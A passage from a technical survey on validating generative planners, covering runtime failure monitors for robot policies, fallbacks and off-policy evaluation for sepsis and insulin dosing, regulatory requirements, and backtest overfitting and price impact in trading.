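Disagreement among plans in a single batch is just as ambiguous. Suppose the crate is in the middle of the lane and the monitor samples eight plans, each moving the car some distance sideways.

| Sideways positions of eight plans (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Four at −1.5, four at +1.5 | 1.50 | 0.69 |
| −1.4, −1.0, −0.6, −0.2, +0.2, +0.6, +1.0, +1.4 | 0.92 | 2.08 |

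The first batch contains two good options. The plans in the second are spread out, and several hit the crate. The standard deviation is higher for the first batch, even though the second is more uncertain, but entropy ranks them correctly. To compute entropy, one divides the road into strips, here 0.4 metres wide, finds the share $p_k$ of plans in each strip, and takes $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. The value is low when the plans are concentrated in a few strips, however far apart those are.

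This works because good options in robotics are usually distinct, such as going left or right, or picking up one block or another. But entropy doesn't distinguish good plans from bad ones if the sampler is consistently wrong. For example, eight plans that all drive into the crate at the same point have zero entropy.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) combines entropy with a test of whether the scene is unfamiliar. Its monitor, FIPER, includes a small network trained to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on scenes from successful runs. It copies poorly on unfamiliar scenes, so a large error indicates novelty. FIPER raises an alarm only when both novelty and entropy, each summed over a recent window, exceed their thresholds.

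The next table gives averages over three simulated tasks and two real ones. Alarm times are shares of the maximum length of a run.

| Alarm requires | Type of threshold | Failures detected | False alarms on successful runs | Mean alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Set separately for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signs | Band for the whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signs | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
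| Either sign | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either sign | Set separately for each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The first row shows the main version of FIPER, but the method's proven bound on false alarms applies only to the second and third rows. The false-alarm rates in those rows were 13% and 16%, above the targets of 1% to 10%. This is probably because the bound covers successful runs in familiar conditions, while the tests also included successful runs in unfamiliar ones. Römer and colleagues also chose the window lengths and threshold type that scored best across these same tasks, so FIPER might perform worse on a new task.

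The base rate of failure matters as much to whoever answers the alarms. If 50 runs in 1,000 fail, the first version raises about 46 correct alarms and 333 false ones, so about one alarm in eight is real. That is acceptable if the robot just pauses for a second, but not if each alarm stops a car or calls a doctor. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach for driving planners and treats either an unfamiliar scene or an uncertain plan as unsafe. This catches more failures, but the extra alarms are acceptable only if the car has a harmless fallback.

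Sentinel and FIPER need a batch of samples at every replan, but *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs only the actions the policy already outputs. It computes the mean squared difference between successive action chunks where they overlap, and the overall size of the commands, since oversized corrections often come before a failure. A small recurrent network turns the history of these two numbers into a probability of failure, adding about 3 milliseconds. Because ActProbe compares the chunks themselves, it would register the left-right alternation that Sentinel's consistency monitor misses. Unlike the other two, it has to train on failed runs as well as successful ones.

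Huang and colleagues measured how well ActProbe ranks runs after the first quarter of the available time. On tasks absent from its training, it scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 74% of the time, compared with an average of about 65% for the best competing method and 50% for guessing. ActProbe's default threshold is meant to limit false alarms to 15% of successful runs. When they moved ActProbe from simulation to a real humanoid robot without retraining, it was right in 11 of 24 trials, and the two competing methods were right in 5 and 1. The better of two fixed rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have been right in at least 12.

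These alarm times are all measured from the start of a run, but whether a fallback can prevent harm depends on how much time is left before the harm occurs. In a one-minute task, an alarm at 30% comes after 18 seconds, which is early if the robot would drop the cup at 40 seconds but too late if the robot dropped it at 10.

Monitors also detect task failure, which is not the same as unsafe behavior. In the PACS experiments, the unfiltered policies completed 79% of their tasks but broke a safety constraint in every run. A monitor calibrated on those successes would classify the violations as normal. Monitors can give early warning and reduce how often the fallback has to act, but a checker still has to enforce the safety limits.

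### Fallbacks for a patient and a portfolio

Treatment planners of this kind are research systems tested on old records, so their fallbacks exist only as designs. The artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically, is closer to practice, and Phan and colleagues used one as a case study for their version of Simplex. A medical fallback can't simply stop treatment. For an artificial pancreas, suspending insulin is the right response when blood sugar is falling, but leaving it off for hours when blood sugar is high can put a person with type 1 diabetes in hospital.

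For the septic patient, stopping the vasopressor would let blood pressure collapse within minutes. Holding the last dose is safer, but only while the patient's condition stays much the same. A better fallback is to hold the dose, call a clinician and return to the unit's standard protocol. The call helps only if it comes early enough for the clinician to arrive and understand the case, which is much harder to ensure when software adjusts a pump every minute than when the plan has four-hour steps.

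Even the standard protocol may be unsafe from some of the states the planner leaves the patient in. By hour 12, the plan has given 1,750 ml of fluid. If the protocol opens with a large dose of fluid and staff start it from the beginning, a patient with a weak heart could receive far too much. The protocol therefore needs an entry point that accounts for earlier treatment. Nobody can compute $\mathcal{R}$ for a patient, but a hospital can restrict the planner to doses and totals from which its clinicians already know how to continue.

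The monitors are harder to transfer to treatment planning. FIPER was calibrated on 10 to 50 successful runs of the policy it monitored, and a treatment planner that has not yet been used on patients has no such runs. Disagreement within a batch of generated plans would also be harder to interpret, because a split between more fluid and more vasopressor may reflect a real choice between treatments.

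In trading, the obvious fallback is to cancel all open orders and send no more. This works fairly well for the sale of 10,000 shares. If the planner stops after the first step, the seller still has 6,000 shares, and a person can decide what to do with them. It works badly when positions depend on each other. Suppose a planner buys $10 million of one company's shares and is about to sell short the same amount of a similar company's, so that if prices fell generally, gains on the second position would largely offset losses on the first. Stopping between the two trades leaves the whole purchase exposed, and a 2% fall uses up the $200,000 loss limit. Selling everything at once can push the price down further. A safer fallback would complete the second trade or reduce the position slowly on a fixed schedule.

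Cancelling an order also takes time, and the order may go through before the request arrives. The checker should therefore count every open order as if it had already gone through. With a limit of 10 million, a position of 8 million and open purchases of 1.5 million, it can approve purchases of at most another 0.5 million.

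## Judging treatment plans that no patient has followed

A fallback can limit the harm from a bad treatment plan, but a hospital also needs to know whether patients would do better under the planner than under its doctors' decisions. Past records don't show this directly, because the doctors chose the treatments. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how patients would have fared under a different policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next treatment from the patient's current state. A generative planner follows a policy when it samples a plan, gives the first dose and replans.

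### Four patients out of 5,000

The most direct method uses the patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. Suppose a hospital has records of 5,000 patients with sepsis, each covering 20 decisions four hours apart. If the doctors chose the policy's dose 70% of the time, independently at each decision, the share of patients whose treatment matched the policy throughout would be $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008, which is 4 patients. If all four survived, the estimated survival rate would be 100%, but the data would still be compatible with a death rate of up to 53%.

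Importance sampling extends this idea to policies that choose doses at random. Each recorded patient $i$ gets a weight $w_i$, and the estimate is the weighted average of their outcomes $G_i$:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The product runs over the patient's $T_i$ decisions. At each one, $\pi$ is the probability that the new policy gives the recorded dose $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\pi_b$ is the probability that the doctors do. For a generative planner, an assessor could estimate $\pi$ by sampling 100 plans and counting how many begin with that dose. The doctors' probabilities must be estimated from similar patients in the records, and small errors multiply across decisions. If the estimate of $\pi_b$ is 5% too high at each of a patient's 20 decisions, that patient's weight is too small by a factor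 of 2.7.

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, set $G_i$ to 100 for a survivor and 0 for a patient who died, so $\hat V$ is an estimated survival percentage. They also report the effective sample size, which indicates how many patients the estimate really depends on:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, four patients have equal weights and the rest have zero, so the effective sample size is 4. To avoid so many zeros, Sun and Tang evaluate a softened policy, which follows the learned one 90% of the time and imitates the doctors otherwise. This would raise the effective sample size to about 13, but the estimate would describe the softened policy instead of the learned one, and 13 patients are still very few.

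### Sicker patients get more vasopressors

The estimate can be wrong even with millions of patients, because doctors don't choose doses at random. They give more vasopressor to sicker patients, who are more likely to die anyway. Here is an invented group of 1,000 patients in which the higher dose helps everyone.

| Severity | Vasopressor dose | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
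| Mild | Low | 700 | 35 | 5% |
| Mild | High | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Severe | Low | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Severe | High | 150 | 60 | 40% |

The higher dose lowers mortality in both groups. But 25.6% of all patients on the higher dose died, compared with 8% of those on the lower dose, because most of the severely ill got the higher dose. Severity confounds the comparison because it affects both the treatment and the outcome.

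Now suppose a policy gives everyone the low dose. This would raise mortality in the whole group from 12.4% to 14%, or 16 extra deaths. But if the records don't include severity, importance sampling would use the 750 patients who got that dose and estimate a mortality of 8%. The policy would then appear to prevent a third of the deaths.

If the records included severity, an assessor could compare patients within each severity group and get the right answer. Real records contain much of this information (Sun and Tang use 38 features), but a doctor may raise the dose because the patient's skin looks mottled or a nurse is worried, and the reason may go unrecorded. No statistical method can rule out such a hidden cause from the records alone. Collecting more records of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

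### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known attempt to learn sepsis treatment from records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It learned from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays. For each four-hour step of a stay, it chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. In a second database, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the AI Clinician recommended.

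That result does not show that the recommendations were good, because the harmful low-dose policy above would pass the same test. Of the patients whose treatment matched that policy, 8% died, compared with 25.6% of the others.

The criticism came quickly. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), by Gottesman and colleagues, warned that a learned policy may lack information the doctors had and that its estimated benefit may rest on data from very few patients. Three of its authors had worked on the AI Clinician. Sun and Tang recount two objections to the four-hour steps: Schulam and Saria (2018) showed that grouping data this way can bias what a model learns, and Jeter and colleagues (2019) argued that the steps may miss rapid changes in a patient's condition.

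Later researchers responded to some of this, for example by reporting effective sample sizes, but the matching test is still used. In *medDreamer*, Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) plot mortality against the difference between the dose doctors gave and the dose recommended by the learned policy. They treat a V shape, with the lowest mortality where the two doses agree, as the sign of a good policy.

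### Learned value models

A value model uses the records more efficiently, because it learns from single steps and doesn't need patients who followed the whole policy. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward if a patient in state $s$ gets dose $a$ now and follows the policy afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s', \pi(s'))\,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If doctors rarely gave a dose to patients in a given state, the network has to extrapolate that dose's value. Training then favours the doses the network overrates, just as choosing plans by a critic's score favours the plans the critic overrates.

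A value model's estimates can also look more precise than they are. Sun and Tang evaluated the same policies with a value model and with importance sampling. The 95% intervals were usually about 0.2 or 0.3 points wide with the value model and 4 or 5 points wide with importance sampling. Several of the narrow intervals don't contain their own estimates. The narrow intervals probably account for which patients happened to be in the test set but not for errors in the value model.

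*Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* trains one diffusion model to generate the reward that follows a treatment and another to generate the patient's next state. A value network then learns from these generated outcomes. The diffusion models produce single steps rather than whole plans. The simulated tests on MIMIC-III compared the method with three earlier ones only by reward.

The theory in the same work gives a sense of how much data such estimates can need. With $n$ records, $d_s$ patient features and $d_a$ doses, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to

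$$n^{-\alpha/(2d_s+d_a+2\alpha)}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $\alpha$ measures how smoothly outcomes depend on the patient's state and treatment. With 13 features, two doses and $\alpha=1$, the exponent is $-1/30$, so halving the guaranteed error takes $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times as many records. The same work also proves a limit on what any method can achieve. The exponent in that limit is $-1/17$ here, so no method could guarantee to halve the error with less than about 130,000 times as many records. These are worst cases, and real patients may be more predictable.

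The guarantee also assumes that the records cover every combination of state and treatment that the policies under consideration could reach. Intensive-care records can't meet this assumption, because doctors don't withhold vasopressors from patients in deep shock as an experiment.

### Scores from simulated patients

The other alternative is to let the policy treat simulated patients, whose responses come from a learned dynamics model. In *Medical world models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that such a model's errors can build up over many steps. Confounding affects simulators too. A simulator trained on the invented group's data, with severity left out, would predict that a higher dose makes patients more likely to die.

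Three recent systems get their main results from models of this kind:

- OGSRL, from Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, trains a policy in a simulator that looks up similar past patients to predict what happens next. A component called the guardian penalizes treatments that are rare in the data.
- ClinSDT, from Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClinSDT*, is a decision transformer that receives short descriptions of the patient's condition, recent response and current risks, encoded by a language model, alongside the numbers. A separate network, the forecaster, predicts how the patient will respond to each dose.
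- medDreamer compresses the patient's history into a hidden state, including which measurements are missing and how long ago each was last taken. It trains first on real histories extended by ten imagined steps, then on fully imagined ones.

| System | Records | Reported result for sepsis | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGSRL | 18,923 stays, MIMIC-III | Mortality of 1.4%, against 6.3% under doctors | The type of simulator it trained in |
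| ClinSDT | About 18,600 stays in MIMIC-III and 74,800 in MIMIC-IV | Severity score falls by 8.75 points in 40 hours (MIMIC-III) or 0.45 (MIMIC-IV) | Its own forecaster |
| medDreamer | 21,233 patients, MIMIC-IV | Mortality of 14.3%, against 23.4% under doctors | Inferred from predicted reward |

No patient received a dose on the advice of any of these systems. Every improvement in the table is a prediction by a model.

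OGSRL's 78% reduction in mortality is the most dramatic result. Yan and colleagues started simulated patients from the states of real test patients, let the policy treat them and counted how many reached a state labelled as dead. Because the policy had trained in the same kind of simulator, it could have learned treatments that exploit the simulator's errors, and the test would count those as successes. Yan and colleagues also say they trained the simulator on the complete dataset, so its training data may have included the test patients.

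The simulator also lacks two important measurements, blood pressure and lactate, though its 13 features include oxygen levels, urine output and bilirubin. Doctors give vasopressors mainly because blood pressure is low. As with the missing severity column, the simulator therefore can't properly separate the drug's effect from the reason for giving it.

ClinSDT's results are hard to compare with those of other methods because each method's score came from its own forecaster. A method can score higher because it treats patients better or because its forecaster is more optimistic. ClinSDT's ten-step score rose by 3.49 points in the second stage of training, which updates both the policy and the forecaster. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are not observed improvements in patients.

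ClinSDT's scores have two further problems. Wu and colleagues set the decision transformer's target reward to each test patient's actual later improvement, which a doctor at the bedside wouldn't know. The severity score, SAPS-II, also looks wrong in the MIMIC-III data. Its average starting value was 81.8, which the standard formula converts into a risk of death of more than 90%, but 5.9% of the patients Sun and Tang drew from the same database died. A fall of 8.75 points on this scale therefore has no clear clinical meaning.

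To estimate mortality under medDreamer's policy, Xu and colleagues first plotted the recorded patients' mortality against the reward that the model expected for them. They then took the average expected reward for the policy's treatments and read off the corresponding mortality. If the model overrates those treatments, the estimated mortality falls. The published numbers are also inconsistent. The table gives an estimate of 14.25%, which is outside its own 95% interval of 14.6% to 17.5%, and the headline reduction of 11.19 points is 9.19 points in the table.

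medDreamer scored highest on two of the three versions of importance sampling that Xu and colleagues used, which gives it some support. They don't report an effective sample size in the main results, so it isn't clear how many patients those scores depend on. A medDreamer policy trained only on imagined patients did as well on the same two measures, so the results don't show that the first stage of training, on real histories, improved the policy.

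medDreamer's recommendations do suggest a hypothesis. It uses moderate vasopressor doses more often than doctors do and gives much less fluid. Researchers could test that strategy in a trial without using medDreamer at all.

### Rejecting treatments that are rare in the data

Policies that train in simulators can stray into combinations of patient state and treatment that the records rarely cover. OGSRL's guardian estimates how densely the records cover each combination, then sets a threshold so that a chosen share of the recorded combinations falls below it. Training penalizes policies that often visit combinations below the threshold. The policy agreed with the doctors on 55% of decisions with the guardian and on almost none without it.

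However, the guardian checks only one step at a time, and a series of common steps can add up to a course of treatment that nobody has received. If the 55% agreement were independent at each of 20 decisions, we would expect about 0.1 patients in the dataset to have followed the policy throughout. In practice, agreement probably clusters in patients who need little treatment, so a few may have followed it, but we could learn little from them about patients in shock.

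Rare treatments aren't necessarily bad, and the guardian would reject a better dose that no doctor had tried. It would also accept a mistake that many doctors make. Yan and colleagues therefore add separate limits on two predicted measurements, requiring an oxygen saturation of at least 92% and a urine output of at least 0.5 ml per kg per hour. Because these limits apply to predictions, a policy that satisfies them in the simulator can still violate them in a patient.

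Yan and colleagues prove a bound on how reliably the guardian identifies well-covered combinations. As printed, the bound would give 99% confidence with a margin of 0.01 from about 15 records, which is implausible for 13 features and two doses. The standard inequality for averages squares the margin instead of the number of records, and would require about 23,000 records. The bound also applies to a different classifier from the one in the experiments, so the main evidence for the guardian is the measured rise in agreement.

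### How often to decide

Most learned sepsis policies still use the AI Clinician's four-hour steps. Shorter steps seem better because a patient's blood pressure can collapse within minutes. Sun and Tang compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on 18,377 stays from MIMIC-III. They trained a policy at each step length and tested every policy on data at all four, repeating or combining doses where the step lengths differed.

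The table shows the estimated survival percentages for their main training method. The doctors' figure was 94.1.

| Interval in test data | 1-hour policy | 2-hour policy | 4-hour policy | 8-hour policy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 | 26–50 |
| 2 hours | 93.5 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 45–81 |
| 4 hours | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 144–163 |
| 8 hours | 94.1 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 306–341 |

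Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies were the best and most stable overall, but the evidence is weak. The 95% interval includes the doctors' score in 15 of the 16 cases and misses it by 0.03 points in the other. The test set had about 2,750 patients, but the estimates for hourly steps depended on the equivalent of at most 50.

The pattern changed with a second training method. The eight-hour policy scored highest on the one-hour, two-hour and four-hour data, so anyone who looked only at the score would have picked it. But one of those scores, 96.9, had an effective sample size of 2.2.

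Shorter steps make the policy more realistic but harder to evaluate, because each extra decision is another chance to differ from the doctors. In the earlier example, hourly steps would turn 20 decisions into 80. The doctors would have to agree with the policy on about 91% of decisions, instead of 70%, to leave the same four patients.

Testing a short-step policy on coarser data doesn't solve this. On four-hour data, the one-hour policy receives new patient data only every four hours, so Sun and Tang had to repeat its first dose throughout each four-hour period. The test therefore leaves out the main advantage of hourly decisions, which is the ability to respond to changes in the patient sooner.

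### Evidence from patients

The evidence for automated insulin dosing is stronger. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator of type 1 diabetes from equations for how the body handles glucose and insulin, and in 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it in place of animal tests for closed-loop controllers. Trials in people still followed. In a six-month randomized trial that Brown and colleagues published in 2019, 112 people used a closed-loop system and 56 used a sensor and pump without automatic control. The share of time that blood sugar was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59% in the other group.

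Sepsis is much harder to simulate. An insulin controller mainly manages blood glucose, which a sensor measures every few minutes, and a person's response to insulin can be studied over many days. Septic patients differ widely, and survival, the outcome that matters most, can be observed only once per patient. The closed-loop system in the trial used a controller designed by engineers, so its success doesn't validate policies learned from patient records.

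*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a small trial in which 16 hospital patients received insulin doses from a learned policy. Their average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. There was no control group, and glucose often improves in hospital anyway. The trial shows that doctors can use a learned dosing policy under supervision, but not that it works better than their own dosing.

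Nearly all the published evidence on learned dosing policies for sepsis is retrospective, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that clinical use of such methods remains limited. A hospital could begin by running a planner without showing doctors its recommendations. This would reveal missing data, absurd doses and how often the planner's doses differ from the doctors'. It wouldn't reveal whether the planner saves lives, because patients would still receive the doctors' doses.

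Measuring a planner's effect on survival requires a randomized trial. If medDreamer cut mortality from 23.4% to 14.3%, a trial with about 560 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such an effect would be extraordinary in intensive care, where most large trials find no difference in mortality. A trial would need about 13,600 patients to have the same chance of detecting a more plausible reduction of two percentage points.

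### What regulators require

In the United States, some decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. It must satisfy four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

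The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in 2026, explains how the agency applies these conditions. A planner that reads a continuous blood-pressure signal would probably fail the first condition. The fourth is the greater obstacle for generative planners, because a doctor can check whether a proposed dose is reasonable but can't trace how millions of weights produced it, especially while treating a patient in shock. Software that controls a pump directly also fails the third, because it acts instead of recommending.

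A planner that fails any condition is a medical device, and the manufacturer generally needs FDA authorization to sell it, supported by evidence appropriate to the risk. If the planner could seriously harm patients, a trial of it normally needs approval from both the FDA and an ethics board before it starts.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, and in class III, the highest, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. A vasopressor planner would almost certainly be in class III, even if a doctor approved every dose. An independent body must assess such a planner before sale, and the manufacturer normally has to carry out a clinical investigation, with narrow exceptions. A clinical investigation must involve human subjects, so off-policy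 estimates can support an application to start one but can't replace it.

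## Validating planners that trade or allocate money

A trading firm can run a planner over last year's prices in minutes and calculate what it would have earned. Because this test, called a backtest, is quick and puts no money at risk, developers repeat it many times as they adjust the planner. With enough repetitions, even a planner with no skill can produce excellent results by chance.

### The best of 1,000 strategies without skill

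Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the interest on safe deposits, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. If the daily returns above interest have average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, the annual ratio is

$$\mathrm{SR} = \sqrt{252}\ \frac{\bar r}{s}$$

Over a year of about 252 trading days, the average return grows 252-fold but the standard deviation grows only $\sqrt{252}$-fold, so the annual Sharpe ratio is $\sqrt{252}$ times the daily one. The American stock market's long-run annual Sharpe ratio has been roughly 0.4.

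Suppose a strategy has no skill, so its true ratio is zero. The average of its 252 daily returns will still differ from zero by chance, with a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{252}$. Multiplying by $\sqrt{252}/s$ gives the measured ratio a standard deviation of 1, so one year's result is roughly a draw from a standard normal distribution. If a developer tests 1,000 such strategies independently, the chance that every one of them scores below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^{1000}$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a single draw does. This reaches one half at $x = 3.20$. The average best score is slightly higher, at 3.24, because the best score occasionally lands far above the rest. For $N$ strategies, a common approximation is

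$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}] \approx (1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{Ne}\right), \qquad \gamma \approx 0.577$$

which gives 3.26 for 1,000. The developer should therefore expect to find a strategy that appears to do eight times as well as the market, even though none of them works.

A developer can easily reach 1,000 attempts with a generative planner by combining five guidance strengths, five planning horizons, four numbers of denoising steps and ten random seeds. Variants of one planner tend to make similar trades, which lowers the expected best score. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.75, that score halves to 1.6. Longer tests also lower it, because the standard deviation of the measured ratio after $T$ years is $1/\sqrt{T}$. With ten years of data, the best of 1,000 independent strategies scores about 1.0 on average.

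The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted error rate by the number of attempts. To keep a 5% error rate over 1,000 attempts, a strategy needs a one-year ratio of at least 3.9. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado proposed in 2014, compares the measured ratio with the expected best score instead of with zero:

$$\mathrm{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{SR} - \mathbb{E}[\text{best}]}{\text{standard error of SR}}\right)$$

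The standard error of the Sharpe ratio accounts for skewed returns and for extreme gains and losses. A strategy with a one-year Sharpe ratio of 3.5 would seem almost certain to have skill if it were the only one tested. If it was the best of 1,000 strategies tested, its deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.59, below the usual requirement of 0.95.

Another method tests the procedure for selecting a strategy. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues divide the price history into, for example, 16 blocks, pick the best strategy on eight of them, and see how it ranks against the others on the remaining eight. They repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing the eight blocks. If the winner ranks in the bottom half about as often as in the top half, the procedure is no better than picking a strategy at random.

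The first two corrections require a count of all the developer's attempts, including deleted runs. Even that count may omit attempts by other researchers who searched the same public prices and published only what worked. Holding back the last two years of data for a final test avoids much of this problem, but only the first time. If the planner fails and the developer adjusts it and tests it again, those two years become part of the data used in the search.

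### Why more history doesn't settle it

Suppose a strategy has a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, slightly better than the market's. Its measured ratio is two standard errors above zero only after 16 years, since $0.5 \times \sqrt{16} = 2$. By then, much of the data comes from a market with different participants, fees and technology.

Investors also change the market by exploiting the patterns they find. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 published patterns that seemed to predict share returns. The returns were 26% lower after the original data ended, and 58% lower after publication. Selection can explain at most the first drop, and the further drop suggests that investors read the research and traded on it. A planner that passes a backtest may therefore have found a real pattern that is already disappearing. Road planners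 have an easier job in this respect, because an obstacle in the road doesn't change as more cars learn to avoid it.

Developers commonly retrain the planner every year on past data only and test it on the following year. This imitates real use and prevents future prices from leaking into training, but it covers only one history. If that history contains a single banking crisis, the developer has only one example of how the planner behaves in one.

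### Orders that move the price

The recorded prices in a backtest do not respond to the planner's orders, just as recorded cars in non-reactive traffic can't brake for the car under test. Suppose a planner has an hour to sell 10,000 shares, and the recorded price stays at $50.00 throughout. In the replay, every schedule brings in $500,000, and selling everything at once also avoids the risk of waiting. A planner that learned from this replay would sell as fast as possible, which pushes the price down most in a real market.

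Traders estimate this cost with a rule of thumb that fits many markets fairly well:

$$\text{average cost} \approx \sigma\,\sqrt{Q/V}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the share's daily volatility, $Q$ is the size of the order and $V$ is the number of shares traded in a day. The next table applies the rule to a $50 share with a daily volatility of 2% and a daily volume of 1 million shares. A planner correctly predicts that the share will rise by 0.3% and buys it. The table leaves out the cost of selling the shares later.

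| Shares bought | Profit in the replay | Cost of moving the price | Profit after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 | $500 |
| 40,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 | −$2,000 |
| 250,000 | $37,500 | $125,000 | −$87,500 |

The forecast is equally good in all three rows, but the strategy is profitable only on a small scale. A more detailed replay uses the full order book, so a large purchase uses up the cheapest offers and moves on to more expensive ones. This captures part of the cost, but it can't show other traders withdrawing their offers when they notice a large buyer, because the recorded traders never saw one.

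A firm's records of its own past orders do contain these reactions, but they are confounded in the same way as hospital records. Brokers often sell faster when a price is already falling, so fast selling looks more harmful than it is.

### What the published models have shown

*Diffusion-DFL* (2025) uses a diffusion model to choose a portfolio. It isn't a generative planner in the strict sense, because it samples possible returns for the next day and leaves the decision to a conventional optimiser. The optimiser chooses the share of the money $z$ to put in each stock by minimizing

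$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,(z^\top y)^2 - z^\top y\right]$$

where $y$ is the vector of returns and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for risk. The shares of the money must add up to 1 and none can be negative. Most forecasting models learn to minimize their prediction error. In decision-focused learning, the approach that *Diffusion-DFL* extends, training passes through the optimiser and rewards forecasts that lead to good decisions.

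An invented production problem shows the advantage of sampling. Each product usually earns about 1 per unit, but one time in five it loses about 3. The average is slightly positive, so the best plan based on a single predicted value is to produce as much as possible. Sampling both outcomes leads to a plan that produces less. With ten products, sampling reduced the average cost from 1.99 to 0.36, on a scale that penalizes losses heavily.

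The financial test used daily prices of 50 stocks from the S&P 500 index. The model trained on data from 2004 to 2013 and chose a new portfolio every day from 2015 to 2017.

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Single forecast, trained for accuracy | 0.04% |
| Single forecast, trained for decisions | 0.07% |
| Normal distribution, trained for decisions (better of two versions) | 0.14% |
| Diffusion model, trained for accuracy | 0.13% |
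| Diffusion model, trained for decisions (better of two versions) | 4.17% |

*Diffusion-DFL* doesn't state what period these returns cover. The first four are believable as daily returns, since 0.07% a day is about 19% a year. But at 4.17% a day, $1,000 would grow to about $30 million in a year. An investor would earn roughly that daily return by knowing each evening which of the 50 stocks would rise most the next day. It therefore looks more like the result of future prices leaking into the test, or a mistake in the units, than skill. If 4.17% is an annual return, the method did much worse than the index, which returned more than 11% a year, including dividends, over the same period.

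The published margin of error, 0.24 points, measures how much ten training runs differed over the same three years, so it doesn't show how much results would vary in other periods. The test also seems to ignore trading costs. If replacing the whole portfolio cost 0.1% of its value, doing so every trading day would cost about 25% a year.

Training for decisions makes such a model harder to check. The diffusion model's return forecasts had a typical error of 0.063, compared with 0.027 for the single forecast trained for accuracy. An assessor who compared the forecasts with actual returns would reject the model, even though it was never meant to forecast accurately. Almost the only other evidence is the portfolio's results, which have all the problems of backtests.

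FlowOE, the flow-matching model that imitates expert strategies for selling large blocks, does include the effect of its own orders. It was tested in a mathematical model of a market where volatility varies over time and the cost of an order grows less than proportionally with its size. There it earned more than the experts it had learned from, at lower risk. The comparison is fair, but it depends on a cost formula that the researchers chose. There are no published results from trading real money with either FlowOE or *Diffusion-DFL*.

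### Testing in a generated market

A generated market could respond to the planner without relying on a fixed formula. Berti, Prenkaj and Velardi (2025) trained *TRADES*, a diffusion model, on order records for Tesla and Intel shares. It generates the next orders from recent orders and the current order book, so a planner's sale can influence what follows. To test the realism of the generated data, they used it to train a price predictor and measured the predictor's errors on real data. By this measure, TRADES did more than three times as well as earlier simulators on each share. The measure covers only price prediction, so it doesn't account for trading costs or a strategy's profit. They also added a trading agent and found that the generated market reacted to it. Testing an execution planner requires such reactions, but this finding doesn't establish that they are the right size.

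The greatest danger is that the planner and the generated market used to test it have learned the same mistake. Suppose both were trained on ten years of records in which buyers always returned within a minute of a large sale. The planner learns to sell in large pieces a minute apart, and it passes a million simulated days because buyers in the generated market always return too. On the first real day that buyers stay away, it keeps selling into a falling market. The simulation added no evidence about this danger because all million days were generated from the same 2,500 recorded trading days.

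Dai and colleagues note that generative models reproduce typical cases and tend to smooth away rare ones, which makes a generated market calmer than a real one. Confounding affects the generator too. If large sales in the records often follow bad news, the generator may treat the sales as the cause of the fall in price, and a planner tested in that market would trade too slowly.

A generator trained on different shares and years reduces the overlap, and a simulator with traders that follow hand-written rules reduces it further. Developers can also introduce conditions that neither model has learned, such as removing nine-tenths of the buyers halfway through a sale.

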